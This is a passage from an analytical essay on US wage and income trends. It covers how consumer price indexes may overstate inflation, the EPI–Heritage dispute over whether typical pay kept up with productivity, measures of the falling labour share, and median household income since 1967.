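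None of the four official rows shows strong wage growth for these workers. By CPI-U, real wages fell 18% from 1973 to 1995 and did not pass their 1973 level until 2020. By the retrospective CPI, they fell 9.5% to a low in 1993 and passed their 1973 level for good in 2007. Even at the PCE rate of 0.53% a year, real wages would take about 130 years to double. All these figures cover cash wages only and exclude benefits.

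Prices kept rising after the last year in the table. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' Personal Consumption Expenditures price index rose by 5.3% between 2023 and 2025, so the average wage had to reach about $30.50 in 2025 to buy as much as it did in 2023.

### How much the indexes overstate inflation

Most economists who have studied the CPI think it overstates the rise in the cost of living. The best-known estimate of this bias came from the Boskin Commission, five economists whom the Senate asked in 1995 to examine the index. They had a political reason to hurry, because Social Security benefits rise with the CPI. Gordon, one of the five, recalls in his retrospective *The Boskin Commission Report* that they calculated the bias would add $1.07 trillion to the national debt between 1997 and 2008.

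The commission estimated the bias at 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Of this, 0.4 points came from ignoring how shoppers switch between products, with 0.15 from switches such as apples to bananas and 0.25 from switches such as one kind of apple to another. Another 0.1 points came from new, cheaper shops. When a family moved its shopping to a discount store, statisticians treated the lower price as a sign of worse service and recorded no saving.

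The remaining 0.6 points came from better and newer products. The first mobile phone cost about $4,000 in 1984. The CPI didn't include mobile phones until 1998, and by then a much better one cost under $1,000, so the index missed that entire price drop. Changes in quality are hard to account for even with familiar goods. If a new model costs 10% more and lasts twice as long, somebody has to decide how much of the extra 10% is inflation.

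The Bureau of Labor Statistics acted on several of the criticisms. In 1999 it changed the formula that combines prices within most categories, which removed most of the bias from shoppers switching between similar products, such as kinds of apple. Moulton, a former official at both of the agencies that produce the main indexes, estimates that the CPI's bias had fallen to about 0.85 points by 2018. He estimates a smaller bias in the PCE index, about 0.5 points, largely because chaining accounts for most switching between categories.

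Other estimates are close to Moulton's, though not always for the same reasons. Gordon argued in 2006 that the commission had overstated the quality problem and understated the switching problem, and that the total bias in 1995–96 was 1.2 or 1.3 points. He estimated that about 0.8 points remained, or at least 1.0 if new products and longer lives are properly valued. Winship's more recent estimate is 0.7 points for CPI-U and 0.4 for the chained CPI.

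A bias of this size hardly matters from one year to the next, and over decades it matters enormously:

1.0085^50 ≈ 1.53

If an index overstates inflation by 0.85 points every year for fifty years, true real income at the end is about 1.5 times the measured figure. That correction alone would turn the 1.9% rise in the first row of the wage table into a rise of more than 50%. With the PCE figure of half a point a year, true real income is 1.28 times the measured figure after fifty years and 1.65 times after a century. This arithmetic assumes that the bias is the same every year, which is almost certainly wrong over a century.

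### The price of light

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1997), a history of lighting, William Nordhaus argued that price indexes have a large bias. People want light, but a conventional index tracks the prices of its sources, which were first candles, then kerosene and gas, then electricity. When households switch sources, statisticians join the new price series to the old one, so the index shows no change even if the new lamp gives ten times as much light for the same money.

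Nordhaus measured the light itself, in lumen-hours, and tested an old oil lamp with a light meter. He found that conventional methods overstated the rise in the price of light between 1800 and 1992 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or about 3.6% a year. He knew that light was an extreme case. He then guessed which other goods had changed as radically and recalculated wages. By conventional measures, American real wages had grown about 13-fold since 1800. His corrections raised that to 40-fold on cautious assumptions and 190-fold on bold ones.

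The economist Charles Hulten pointed out that a correction that makes growth faster also makes the past poorer, because today's income is the fixed point. Gordon calculated that if inflation had been overstated by 1.5 percentage points a year since 1569, the median income in that year would have been $5.60 in today's money, enough for less than an ounce of potatoes a day. But the paintings of Pieter Bruegel, who died that year, are full of stout, well-dressed people with solid houses. So at some time before the late twentieth century, the bias must have been far smaller or run the other way.

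Gordon found that the CPI understated increases in clothing prices and rents. He compared women's dresses in the Sears catalogue from 1914 to 1988. The standard method at the time compared a dress's price only with that of an identical dress a year later, but shops tended to raise prices when they brought in new styles, so the method missed much of the increase. When Gordon adjusted for the features of each dress, he found that prices rose 1.3% a year faster than the CPI for dresses. He and a co-author also concluded that the CPI understated rent increases by about one point a year on average between 1914 and 2003, most of all in the early postwar decades. If they are right, living standards grew a little more slowly in mid-century than CPI-adjusted incomes suggest.

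Officials at the Bureau of Labor Statistics also complained that the commission paid too little attention to products that got worse, gave the agency too little credit for the adjustments it already made, and stretched evidence about one product to cover others. Gordon replied that the commission had mostly compared independent price data with the finished CPI, so the comparison already reflected the agency's adjustments. He also thought that assuming zero bias was no more scientific than making a careful guess when nobody had done the research. That argument is persuasive, but guesses make up a large part of the total bias estimate, and quoting it to two decimal places can hide how much judgement went into it.

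An index corrected for quality measures how much better off people are, but even with better data it would be a poor guide to whether they find it easier to pay their bills. When statisticians record a safer, more durable car as a price cut, they are describing a real benefit, but the buyer can't spend it on rent. She also usually can't buy a new car built to the standard of 1973 and keep the difference.

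### What food spending implies about real incomes

Economists can also estimate the bias without judging the quality of products one by one. Families spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, a pattern called Engel's law. If two similar families, twenty years apart, have the same real income according to the CPI and face the same price of food relative to other things, they should spend the same share on food. If the later family spends a smaller share, it is probably richer than the CPI implies, and the size of the difference shows how much the index has overstated inflation.

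Dora Costa applied the method to American household surveys from 1888 to 1994, using spending on recreation as well as food, in *Estimating Real Income in the United States from 1888 to 1994* (2001). Her estimates vary a great deal by period:

- From 1888 to 1919 there was almost no bias (−0.1 points a year).
- From 1919 to 1935 the CPI overstated inflation by 0.7 points a year.
- In the 1960s and early 1970s the bias was about 0.4 points.
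- From 1972 to 1982 it was 2.7 points.
- From 1982 to 1994 it was 0.6 points.

For adjusting a century of incomes, this is more useful than a single figure. It is consistent with Hulten and Gordon's view that one cannot project the bias of the 1990s back indefinitely, and it places the worst errors in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the old housing method caused the most error. It also changes some historical trends. Sacerdote (2017) notes in *Fifty Years of Growth in American Consumption, Income, and Wages* that, on Costa's figures, real incomes grew by 0.5% a year between 1919 and 1935 instead of shrinking.

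Sacerdote used these corrections to check the claim that ordinary Americans had made no progress since the 1970s. The hourly pay of production workers hardly changed between 1975 and 2015 when adjusted with CPI-U. It rose by 24%, or about 0.5% a year, with the PCE index, and by about 1% a year with the food-based corrections. He also found that consumption by two-person households with below-median incomes rose between 1960 and 2015 by 62% when adjusted with the ordinary CPI, and by 164% with the corrected one, to about $38,000 a year.

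The gap between 62% and 164% should make readers cautious. The method treats any fall in food's share that the model does not explain as an error in the price index. Winship points out that the results can be erratic. Sacerdote's estimates of the bias fall from 3.6 points a year in 1972–86 to slightly below zero in 1986–96, then rise to 1.7 points and return to zero. Price statistics did not improve, get worse and improve again by that much. Sacerdote evidently had doubts too, since he used 0.6 points for 1996–2006 instead of the 1.7 he had estimated.

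His best evidence doesn't depend on a price index. Among households in the bottom quarter by income, 35% had no indoor plumbing in 1960, 12% in 1970 and practically none in 2015. Vehicles per household in the same group rose from about 0.75 in 1980 to 1.4 in 2015. Homes of below-median families grew from 1,200 to 1,300 square feet between 1993 and 2009. Measures like these exist for only a few goods, and a second car may reflect a second job in the family more than higher pay. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the poorer half of the country gained nothing.

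### One index for people who buy different things

Every index discussed so far describes an average basket weighted by spending, so a household that spends $200,000 a year has ten times as much influence on the basket as one that spends $20,000. This would not matter if all prices changed at the same rate.

Prices don't all rise at the same rate. The Economic Report of the President's *Changes in consumer price indexes, 1984–2025* (2026) shows that consumer prices as a whole rose by 19% between the end of 1983 and the end of 1988. Medical care rose by 38% and shelter by 28%, but clothing rose by only 16% and new cars by 17%. The gap later grew much wider, as college fees and hospital charges climbed while the quality-adjusted prices of televisions and toys fell steeply. In general, prices fell most for goods that factories can make with less and less labour, and rose fastest for housing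 and for services that consist largely of someone's time.

Differences in how households divide their spending can produce large differences in real income. Suppose the price of services rises by 4% a year and the price of goods stays the same. A household that always spends half its budget on each faces 2% inflation, while one that always spends 80% on services faces 3.2%. If both double their nominal income in twenty years, the first is about 35% better off and the second only 7%. A tenant with a child at university and a homeowner with a fixed mortgage might differ by at least that much. The CPI also counts a notional rent for homeowners, which they never actually pay.

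Richer and poorer households can also face different inflation rates. Xavier Jaravel's *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2019) used data on the products that American households bought in shops between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly for households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. Jaravel argues that as the number of affluent customers grew, firms competed to sell them new products, which also held down the prices of the existing products those customers bought, while poorer households bought more of the products that attracted less competition.

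Jaravel's figures cover groceries and other packaged goods, a minority of what people spend, so they don't support an estimate for rent or medical care. But they suggest a problem with correcting all incomes by a single bias estimate. If innovation lowers the cost of living most for the rich, a correction for new products that is right on average overstates income growth for the poor, and incomes adjusted with one index understate the growth of inequality.

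### What no index can settle

Changing the price index cannot alter how much one group gained relative to another, as long as researchers use the same index for everybody. Winship compares the median hourly wages of men and women aged 25 to 54 from 1973 to 2023. Adjusted with CPI-U, men's wages fell 15% and women's rose 25%. With his corrected index, men's wages rose 35% and women's rose 98%. In both cases, women's wages grew by about 46% relative to men's.

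Sacerdote's inflation corrections raise the growth of hourly pay between 1975 and 2015 to about 1% a year, but they also raise the growth of GDP per person from 1.8% to 2.7%, so pay still lags far behind GDP per person. He says that errors in the CPI do not explain the fall in the labour share or the rise in inequality.

Adjusting incomes for inflation also doesn't show why real incomes rose. Televisions became cheaper partly because machines took over much of the assembly and partly because manufacturers moved production to countries with lower wages. A given drop in price raises an American worker's real wage by the same amount, whichever the cause.

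## Whether typical pay kept up with productivity

Most households live mainly on earnings from work, so the claim that typical people shared in the rise depends largely on pay. Two Washington think tanks have compared pay with productivity, or output per hour, and reached opposite conclusions. The Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* finds that productivity has grown almost three times as much as a typical worker's pay since 1979. *Workers' Compensation* (Sherk 2016), a Heritage Foundation report, finds that productivity grew by 81% and pay by 78% between 1973 and 2014. Both use official statistics, and they disagree almost entirely because they chose to compare different things.

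### What the Economic Policy Institute compares

EPI sets productivity and pay at 100 in the first quarter of 1948. At the end of 1979, productivity was at 216.8 and pay at 190.7. By the first quarter of 2026, productivity had risen another 93%, to 418.8, and pay another 34%, to 254.9. EPI's *The widening productivity-pay gap* uses a newer version of the series, which runs to the third quarter of 2026, and puts the increases since 1979 at 96% for productivity and 33% for pay.

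The Economic Policy Institute measures pay as the average hourly compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers in private firms, the same four-fifths of private-sector employees whose wages Winship studied. "Typical" pay is therefore an average that excludes managers and executives, not a median. Productivity is output per hour, after subtracting depreciation, in the whole economy, including government, non-profit institutions and farms. The institute's *Productivity and pay indexes* (2025) lists the same price index for both pay and productivity, the chained CPI extended back to earlier years.

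Counting benefits makes pay growth moderately higher. Adjusted for inflation with the chained CPI, these workers' cash wages rose by about 21% between 1973 and 2023, while EPI's measure of their compensation rose by 28%. Employers have shifted pay towards health insurance and pensions, partly because most benefits are exempt from tax. Sherk (2013), in *Productivity and Compensation*, puts benefits at 13% of all employees' compensation in 1973 and 20% in 2012.

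EPI writes that pay and productivity climbed together until the late 1970s. Its own figures are a little less tidy. Pay kept level with productivity until about 1960, but by the end of 1979 productivity was already 14% ahead. The gap has since widened in bursts, as the growth rates calculated from EPI's index show:

| Period | Productivity | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1948 to end of 1979 | +117% | +91% |
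| End of 1979 to end of 1995 | +18% | −2% |
| End of 1995 to end of 2002 | +14% | +11% |
| End of 2002 to end of 2012 | +16% | +5% |
| End of 2012 to end of 2019 | +10% | +9% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | +14% | +6% |

Pay grew nearly as fast as productivity in the late 1990s and again in the 2010s, when unemployment was falling or low for several years. Dividing the periods at different years would change the percentages somewhat, but a single cause that steadily widened the gap between pay and productivity since 1979 would not produce this pattern.

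Changes in average pay over short periods can be misleading because the average also depends on who is working. EPI's pay index rose 5% in the second quarter of 2020, though few people got a raise that large. Large numbers of low-paid restaurant and shop workers lost their jobs, which raised the average for those who remained.

### How Heritage closes the gap

James Sherk, who also co-wrote the Heritage report on automation, began by reproducing the method EPI used at the time, but for the nonfarm business sector only. It gave productivity growth of 91% and pay growth of 10% between 1973 and 2014, a gap of 81 percentage points. He then changed one choice at a time:

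| Choice | Growth of pay | Growth of productivity | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers' compensation, adjusted with the CPI | 10% | 91% | 81 |
| All employees, with bonuses and stock options | 47% | 91% | 44 |
| Productivity without the self-employed | 47% | 81% | 34 |
| Pay adjusted with the PCE index | 62% | 81% | 19 |
| Pay adjusted with output prices | 78% | 81% | 3 |

The largest step, from 10% to 47%, comes from counting more workers and more kinds of pay. The payroll survey behind the production-worker series leaves out most bonuses, commissions and stock options, which have grown much faster than ordinary wages, especially at the top. Including these payments accounts for about two-fifths of the increase, and including everybody else on the payroll accounts for the rest. Sherk mentions Steve Jobs, who had a salary of $1 a year at Apple but became a billionaire through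 stock options. Including gains like his makes the average a better measure of what firms pay for labour in total, but a worse measure of how pay changed for workers in the middle.

Sherk excludes the self-employed because EPI counted their output but not their earnings. It is hard to say whether a self-employed plumber's income is wages or profit. Self-employment income had also grown by almost a third as a share of the sector's net output since 1973.

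The last two steps concern prices. In Sherk's plumber example, the plumber's pay is by definition everything he produces, but adjusting his pay with the CPI and his output with output prices makes him appear to produce a fifth more than he earns. Some of that difference comes from how statisticians calculate the indexes, and some from goods such as imported oil, which can raise workers' living costs without raising their employers' revenue.

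The objection about mismatched prices is weaker against EPI's current series, which uses one price index for both productivity and pay. In that series, productivity rose by 63% and pay by 17% over the same years, 1973 to 2014. The 46-point gap is a little over half the one Sherk set out to explain. Part of the reduction probably comes from EPI's wider coverage, which includes government, where measured productivity grows slowly. Even after the correction for prices, a large gap remains because EPI excludes the people whose pay rose fastest.

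Sherk's other objection to EPI's pay data is harder to dismiss. The data come from a payroll survey that asks firms about "production and nonsupervisory" workers. Most firms don't classify their staff that way, and many seem to leave out salaried employees. Government researchers found that wages for these workers grew much more slowly in the payroll survey than in a survey of households. Median compensation is therefore a useful check, because it comes from household data.

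EPI and Sherk's 2016 report both subtract depreciation, so the two sides no longer disagree about it. Depreciation matters because firms have moved from buildings and heavy machinery to computers and software that they replace every few years. Sherk calculated in 2013 that gross output per hour in the whole economy had risen by 69% in forty years, but net output per hour by only 58%. He also pointed out that statisticians missed some of the savings when American manufacturers switched to cheaper imported parts, which made the factories look more productive than they were. This error may account for 7% to 18% of measured productivity growth in manufacturing between 1997 and 2007.

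Sherk argues that economic theory gives no reason to expect one group's pay to follow everyone's productivity. He is right, and this is a good objection to using EPI's chart to show that firms in general pay less than competition would require. But the argument from rising incomes depends on whether typical people gained, so excluding executives is an advantage here. Sherk himself recommends measuring living standards with a consumer price index, preferably the PCE. On that basis, the relevant increase in average pay is 62%, and the typical worker's gain was smaller.

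He also offers evidence from single industries. Between 1987 and 2013, output per hour in oil and gas extraction rose by 150% and hourly compensation by 126%. In grocery stores, output per hour rose by 16% and hourly compensation by 19%. The grocery figures fit his view that pay follows productivity, but grocers also have to compete for staff with employers in other industries, so their wages may rise because workers elsewhere became more productive.

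### The three parts of the gap

A short formula makes the dispute easier to follow. Average pay, adjusted with output prices, equals output per hour times the labour share, or workers' part of output. Getting from there to a typical worker's living standard takes two more terms:

typical real pay = output per hour × labour share × (typical pay ÷ average pay) × (output prices ÷ consumer prices)

If typical pay grows more slowly than productivity, at least one of the last three terms must have fallen. Owners may have received a larger share of income, pay may have risen faster for highly paid employees than for the rest, or the things workers buy may have risen in price faster than the things they make. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel, economists long associated with EPI, split the gap this way in 2015, and other researchers have adopted the method.

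In terms of the formula, Heritage's result mainly concerns the labour share. Pay grew by 78% and productivity by 81%, which implies that the labour share of net output, excluding the self-employed, fell by only about 2%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, which counts depreciation and the income of the self-employed in the total, shows that employees' compensation fell from 57.3% in 1973 to 52.2% in 2014. That share has fallen further since, so updating Sherk's comparison would probably widen his 3-point gap.

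The same official shares can be used to divide EPI's gap roughly into two parts. If typical pay had kept pace with productivity since 1979, it would have been about 44% higher in 2025. Pay would have been 12% higher without the fall in the labour share from 57.2% to 50.9%, and about 28% higher without unequal growth among employees. The two effects multiply (1.12 × 1.28 ≈ 1.44). Price differences don't add to the gap, because EPI uses the same prices to adjust pay and productivity for inflation. This estimate somewhat overstates the labour share's part, because gross income includes depreciation and EPI's productivity measure doesn't.

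The main cause of the gap has also changed over time. By 2000, typical pay would have had to be 23% higher to match productivity growth since 1979, but the labour share had hardly changed, at 56.6%, so nearly all the difference had gone to better-paid employees. Between 2000 and 2025, productivity outgrew typical pay by another 17%, and the fall in the labour share would by itself have produced a gap of 11%. Any explanation therefore has to account for both the widening of pay differences that began around 1980 and the shift from pay to profits that came mostly after 2000.

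### Whether faster productivity growth still raises pay

The gap between productivity and pay can grow even while the two remain linked. Jacob Greenspon, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers separate "divergence", a growing gap between productivity and pay, from "delinkage", in which faster productivity growth no longer brings faster pay growth. Their article is one of four on the subject that the *International Productivity Monitor* published in 2021. Sharpe and van Ark (2021) introduced the four articles in *Editors' Overview*.

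They compare pay to the water in a bucket and productivity growth to water from a hose. If the level hardly rises, the hose may be leaking, in which case opening the tap further achieves little. Or the bucket may have a hole, in which case more water from the hose still helps. In the United States, both typical and average pay have diverged from productivity. To find out whether they have also delinked, the three economists estimated an equation of roughly this form:

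growth of pay = a + b × growth of productivity + c × unemployment

They used three-year averages of growth to give pay some time to respond. If b is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth comes with an extra point of pay growth, and if b is 0, it comes with none. The ranges below reflect different periods, price indexes and lengths of average.

| Country and measure of pay | Estimated b |
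|---|---|
| United States, average compensation | 0.6–0.8 |
| United States, median compensation | 0.5–0.7 |
| United States, production and nonsupervisory workers | 0.3–0.9 |
| Canada, average compensation | 0.3–0.7 |

The link between productivity and median pay in the United States is thus strong but incomplete. These estimates suggest that if productivity growth rose from 1% to 2% a year and stayed there, median pay would grow 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year faster. After twenty years, it would be about 10% to 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. In an earlier paper covering 1948 to 2016, Stansbury and Summers had found a link close to one for one.

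The evidence is weaker in Canada. For average pay in recent decades, the estimated link with productivity is not distinguishable from zero. The pay of hourly workers in five industries was strongly linked to productivity from 1961 to 2019, but the estimates for recent years are too imprecise to rule out either a full link or none. Greenspon and colleagues find no link for median pay, though the data are poor. They tentatively conclude that faster productivity growth will tend to raise middle-class incomes in "large relatively closed economies" such as the United States.

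These results give the argument from rising incomes some support. If each advance that raised productivity had also pushed typical pay down as much as it pushed it up, the coefficients would be near zero. But the test relies on changes in growth over a few years. A slow change in technology that lowered workers' share by a little every year would hardly affect b. It would instead be among the other factors holding pay down. The equation also can't show whether higher productivity raises pay or higher pay raises productivity, since firms that have to pay more also have a reason to buy better machines.

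Since 1976, productivity and average pay have grown much faster in the United States than in Canada. But median pay has grown by about the same amount in both countries, because the difference between average and median pay widened much more in the United States. Andrew Sharpe and James Ashwell find that the gap between productivity and median wage growth in Canada has narrowed considerably since 2000.

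The gap between productivity and typical pay was smaller in Britain than in the United States. Andreas Teichgräber and John Van Reenen attribute most of the British gap to rising wage inequality and some to employers' growing non-wage costs, such as pension contributions. The self-employed matter more in their analysis than in most such studies. Many self-employed people work alone, their hours have fallen sharply, and their incomes have grown more slowly than employees' pay.

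### The labour share and its record low

Economists long treated the labour share of income as a constant. From 1951 to 2004, compensation stayed between 54% and 58.4% of American gross domestic income. The share was 56.6% in 2000. After revisions in September 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis puts it at 51.4% for 2024 and 50.9% for 2025.

The measure in most headlines comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which in September 2026 reported a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information, a newsletter. In November, after revisions to the national accounts, the bureau reported 53.0% for the third quarter and called that the lowest on record, so the revised second-quarter figure must be above 53.0%. The costs and prices in the same release imply about 53.4% for the second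 quarter.

Reports in December put workers' share of income below half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) cites Commerce Department data showing that it was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Records began in 1929, when the official figure was 49.5%, so the article is wrong to add that 2026 may be the first year on record below 50%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses the safer wording "the only year since 1929", though one quarter below half doesn't guarantee that the full year will be.

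Comparing employees' share of income with its 1929 level is misleading because far more Americans then worked on their own farms or in their own shops, and none of their income counts as employees' compensation. When a farmer sold his farm and took a factory job, the measured share rose even if he earned the same amount. Much of the share's increase up to 1970 reflects such moves.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly compensation as employees in their sector. Suppose a consultant works 2,000 hours a year and makes $100,000, while employees in her sector average $40 an hour. The method counts $80,000 as pay for her work and $20,000 as a return on capital. If she later makes $160,000 from the same hours and employees' pay hasn't changed, the method still counts $80,000 as pay and counts the other $80,000 as a return on capital, even if her only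 equipment is a laptop.

This affects the trend as well as the level. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a Tax Foundation analysis, DiSalvo and York estimate that the method assigned less than a fifth of proprietors' income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. They think most of that income is pay for work. If so, part of the bureau's record low comes from its assumption.

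DiSalvo and York also object to treating everything outside the labour share as income for owners. They calculate that 50.4 cents of each dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026 went to compensation and 6.7 cents to the self-employed. Nearly 17 cents went to after-tax profits, interest and rent, and a similar amount was depreciation. Most of the rest was taxes on production, imports and company profits. A higher tariff automatically lowers the labour share, even though the revenue goes to the government rather than to owners of capital.

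| Measure | Share of what | Treatment of the self-employed | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Output of nonfarm business | Credited with employees' average hourly pay | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | Gross domestic income | None of their income counts as labour's | 50.9%, 2025 |
| DiSalvo and York | Private income after depreciation and taxes | A separate category | 68.3%, second quarter of 2026 |

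The two official figures are close partly by coincidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate for the self-employed, which raises its figure, but leaves out government and non-profit institutions, which lowers it because almost all income there is compensation.

On their own measure, DiSalvo and York describe a "round trip" in which compensation rose from about 69% of net income in the late 1940s to about 75% in the 1970s, then fell back to 68.3%. They are right that this is far smaller than a fall from two-thirds to a half. But employees' share still fell by nearly 7 points from the 1970s, and the rest of income is not divided as it was in the late 1940s. Capital's share was about 13% then, 17% in 2000 and 22.6% in 2026. In the 1940s, much of that difference went to the self-employed, many of them farmers.

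All three measures show that labour's share has fallen since the 1970s, but by different amounts. Converting the fall into dollars requires more assumptions. Fortune (2026) reports an Axios calculation that the average American would earn $12,000 more a year, or $2 trillion in total, if compensation had kept the share it had 45 years ago. The two figures are consistent only if the total is divided among workers rather than all residents. The calculation also assumes that the economy would have grown just as large if income had been divided differently. Because the $12,000 is an average, it doesn't show how employers would have distributed the extra pay among workers.

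### Rival explanations

EPI blames policy for the gap between pay and productivity. It argues that from the late 1970s governments tolerated high unemployment to restrain inflation, let the minimum wage lag, failed to protect unions from hostile employers, cut taxes on top incomes and deregulated industries such as trucking and airlines. Mishel and Bivens tried to measure the effects in a 2021 article. According to Sharpe and van Ark's summary, the article attributes more than half of the divergence between productivity and median compensation to excess unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and "corporate-driven globalization". It attributes a fair part of the rest to changes such as subcontracting, noncompete agreements, a lower salary threshold for overtime pay and the power of dominant buyers over their suppliers.

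This is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much each cause contributed, but it can't support EPI's statement that deliberate decisions drove the divergence "near-entirely," because the causes overlap. A union may lose members because the law is weak, because imports close the factory or because robots do the welding. If a researcher attributes the whole loss to policy, the estimate of policy's effect may include the effects of trade and automation. EPI also notes that productivity growth slowed in the same era and suggests a connection, but the slowdown began in 1973, before most of the policies it lists.

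Technology could produce both parts of the gap. Computers may widen pay differences by making some skills more valuable and taking over the tasks of people with other skills. They may also shift income to owners, depending on how easily machines can replace workers. For example, if the cost of using machines falls by 10%, firms spend less on them in total if they use only 5% more, but spend more if they use 30% more, and capital's share of income can then rise at labour's expense. Estimating how much automation contributes to wage inequality requires data on particular industries and occupations, which the national totals don't contain.

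Trade works in a similar way. When firms move labour-intensive production abroad, they need fewer workers at home for each dollar of output, and the threat to move can hold down the pay of those who stay. Mishel and Bivens attribute much of this to policy because governments negotiate trade agreements. Another economist could accept the same figures and attribute the lost jobs to market forces or the falling cost of communications.

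Market concentration fits the second development best. A few firms that dominate an industry can raise prices further above their costs, which increases profits relative to pay. They may also face less competition for staff. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second. But the accounts do not separate the return on a productive machine from the gains of a firm with few rivals, so a higher profit share is equally consistent with automation and with monopoly.

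AI cannot explain the gap between typical pay and productivity, which opened after 1979. DiSalvo and York also point out that the largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021, before companies released today's AI tools. Rising profits can't explain much of the gap before 2000, when the labour share was nearly stable. High unemployment plausibly caused part of the gap, because typical pay did best when jobs were plentiful.

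British and Canadian firms could buy the same computers as American firms and import from the same factories in Asia, yet typical workers' pay fell less far behind productivity in Britain and Canada than in the United States. Sharpe and Ashwell argue that Canadian workers lost bargaining power in the last quarter of the twentieth century through high unemployment, falling union membership and rising imports, and that these trends stabilised or reversed after 2000. The difference between countries counts against the idea that technology alone determines the size of the gap. It is weaker evidence against technology as one cause among several, because countries with the same machines available may use them at different rates and in different industries.

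## Who received the growth in household income

Suppose five households earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 a year, and the richest household's income then rises to $160,000. Mean income rises by 20%, but the median stays at $60,000. The richest household's share of total income rises from 33% to 44%.

The median doesn't reflect every change in income either. It would stay the same if the poorest household's income fell to $10,000, so researchers also compare the incomes of groups above and below the middle. Household income is a broader measure than the hourly pay that EPI and Heritage argue about, because it depends on how many people in the household work and for how long, and it includes pensions, interest and cash benefits from the government.

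### The median since 1967

Contreras (2026), in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*, charts the Census Bureau's figures for median household income, which begin in 1967. In 2025 dollars, the median rose from $56,230 in 1967 to $87,460 in 2025, a gain of 56%, or slightly under 0.8% a year. The bureau changed its methods in 2013 and 2017, so comparisons across those years are slightly imprecise.

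The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) puts median household income at a record $87,460 in 2025, 2.6% above 2024. But that is only about 2.5% above 2019, according to CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025*. The median fell to $81,460 in 2022, when prices were rising fast, and did not pass its old peak until 2025.

The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States*, published in September 2025, gives the 2024 median as $83,730 in 2024 dollars. *U.S. Median Household Income Hits Record $87,460 as Child Poverty Falls* (2026) reproduces official figures that give it as $85,210 in 2025 dollars. The amounts differ because the bureau adjusts all earlier years for inflation in each new report. Comparing the 2025 median of $87,460 with $83,730 gives a rise of 4.5%, much of which is inflation.

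Inflation doesn't quite explain the difference, though. Consumer prices rose by about 2.5% in 2025, which would turn $83,730 into about $85,800. The bureau therefore seems to have also lowered its estimate for 2024 by about 0.7%. One possible reason is a new method of estimating international migration, which can change how much weight each kind of household gets in the survey. The Census Bureau's *Median Income of Asian and Hispanic Households Rose From 2023 to 2024* (2025) mentions this method. Without the revision, the rise in 2025 would have been about 1.9%.

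### Comparing the median with GDP per person

Real GDP per person rose about 2.8-fold between 1967 and 2025, while median household income rose 1.56-fold. Critics of the argument from rising incomes often plot both on one chart, which shows a gap that does exist but exaggerates its size.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of price index. The Census Bureau's combination of the retrospective and chained CPIs rose about 7% more than the PCE index between 1973 and 2023. Adjusted with the PCE index, the median would have risen about 67%.

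Part of the gap also comes from shrinking households. The average American household had about 3.3 members in 1967 and has about 2.5 today, so the same income now supports fewer people. Dividing income by the number of members makes the gain look too large, because people who live together can share things like a kitchen. Researchers often divide by the square root of that number instead, which assumes that a household of four needs twice the income of a person living alone.

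| Measure | Change, 1967–2025 |
|---|---|
| Real GDP per person | about +180% |
| Median household income, as published | +56% |
| Median, with the PCE index | about +67% |
| Median, with the PCE index and the square root of household size | about +90% |
| Median, with the PCE index, per household member | about +120% |

The last two rows are approximate because they use the change in average household size for the median-income household. By these estimates, the typical person's income about doubled while output per person nearly tripled.

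Changes in the number of earners per household complicate the comparison further. If one partner in a couple earns $60,000 and the other takes a part-time job for $30,000, household income rises by 50% although nobody has had a raise. Many households gained in this way as women moved into paid work, but they had less time at home. Meanwhile, the population has aged, and more households now consist of one person or a retired couple. These households have one earner or none, which holds down the median even if every working person's pay rises.

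The official median also leaves out taxes and benefits in kind, such as government health insurance. *Middle-Class Redistribution* (2020), by Adam Looney, Jeff Larrimore and David Splinter, accounts for both among the middle three-fifths of non-elderly households. Between 1979 and 2016, these households' market income per person rose by 39%, but their income after taxes and transfers rose by 57%. The two grew at similar rates until 2000, but from then until 2016 income after taxes and transfers grew three times as fast as market income.

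People who say the middle class stagnated are leaving out a good part of its gains. But those who argue from rising incomes usually credit competition among employers with spreading the benefits of machines, and since 2000 Congress has done much of the spreading.

### Income by fifth of households

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan analysis agency, combines tax and survey data to track the income of each fifth of households. Its newest edition, *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), covers 1979 to 2022. The CBO includes Social Security and Medicare in "income before transfers and taxes" and counts as transfers only the benefits that depend on having a low income, such as Medicaid and food assistance.

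Before transfers and taxes, the average income of the highest fifth more than doubled, while the other fifths gained much less. *What Are the Trends in Household Income and Income Inequality from 1979-2019?* (2022) quotes an earlier edition's figures for growth to 2019, which were 114% for the highest fifth, 43% for the middle three fifths and 45% for the lowest. In 2022 the average was $412,600 in the highest fifth and $26,200 in the lowest, according to the Peterson Foundation, a group that campaigns for lower government debt.

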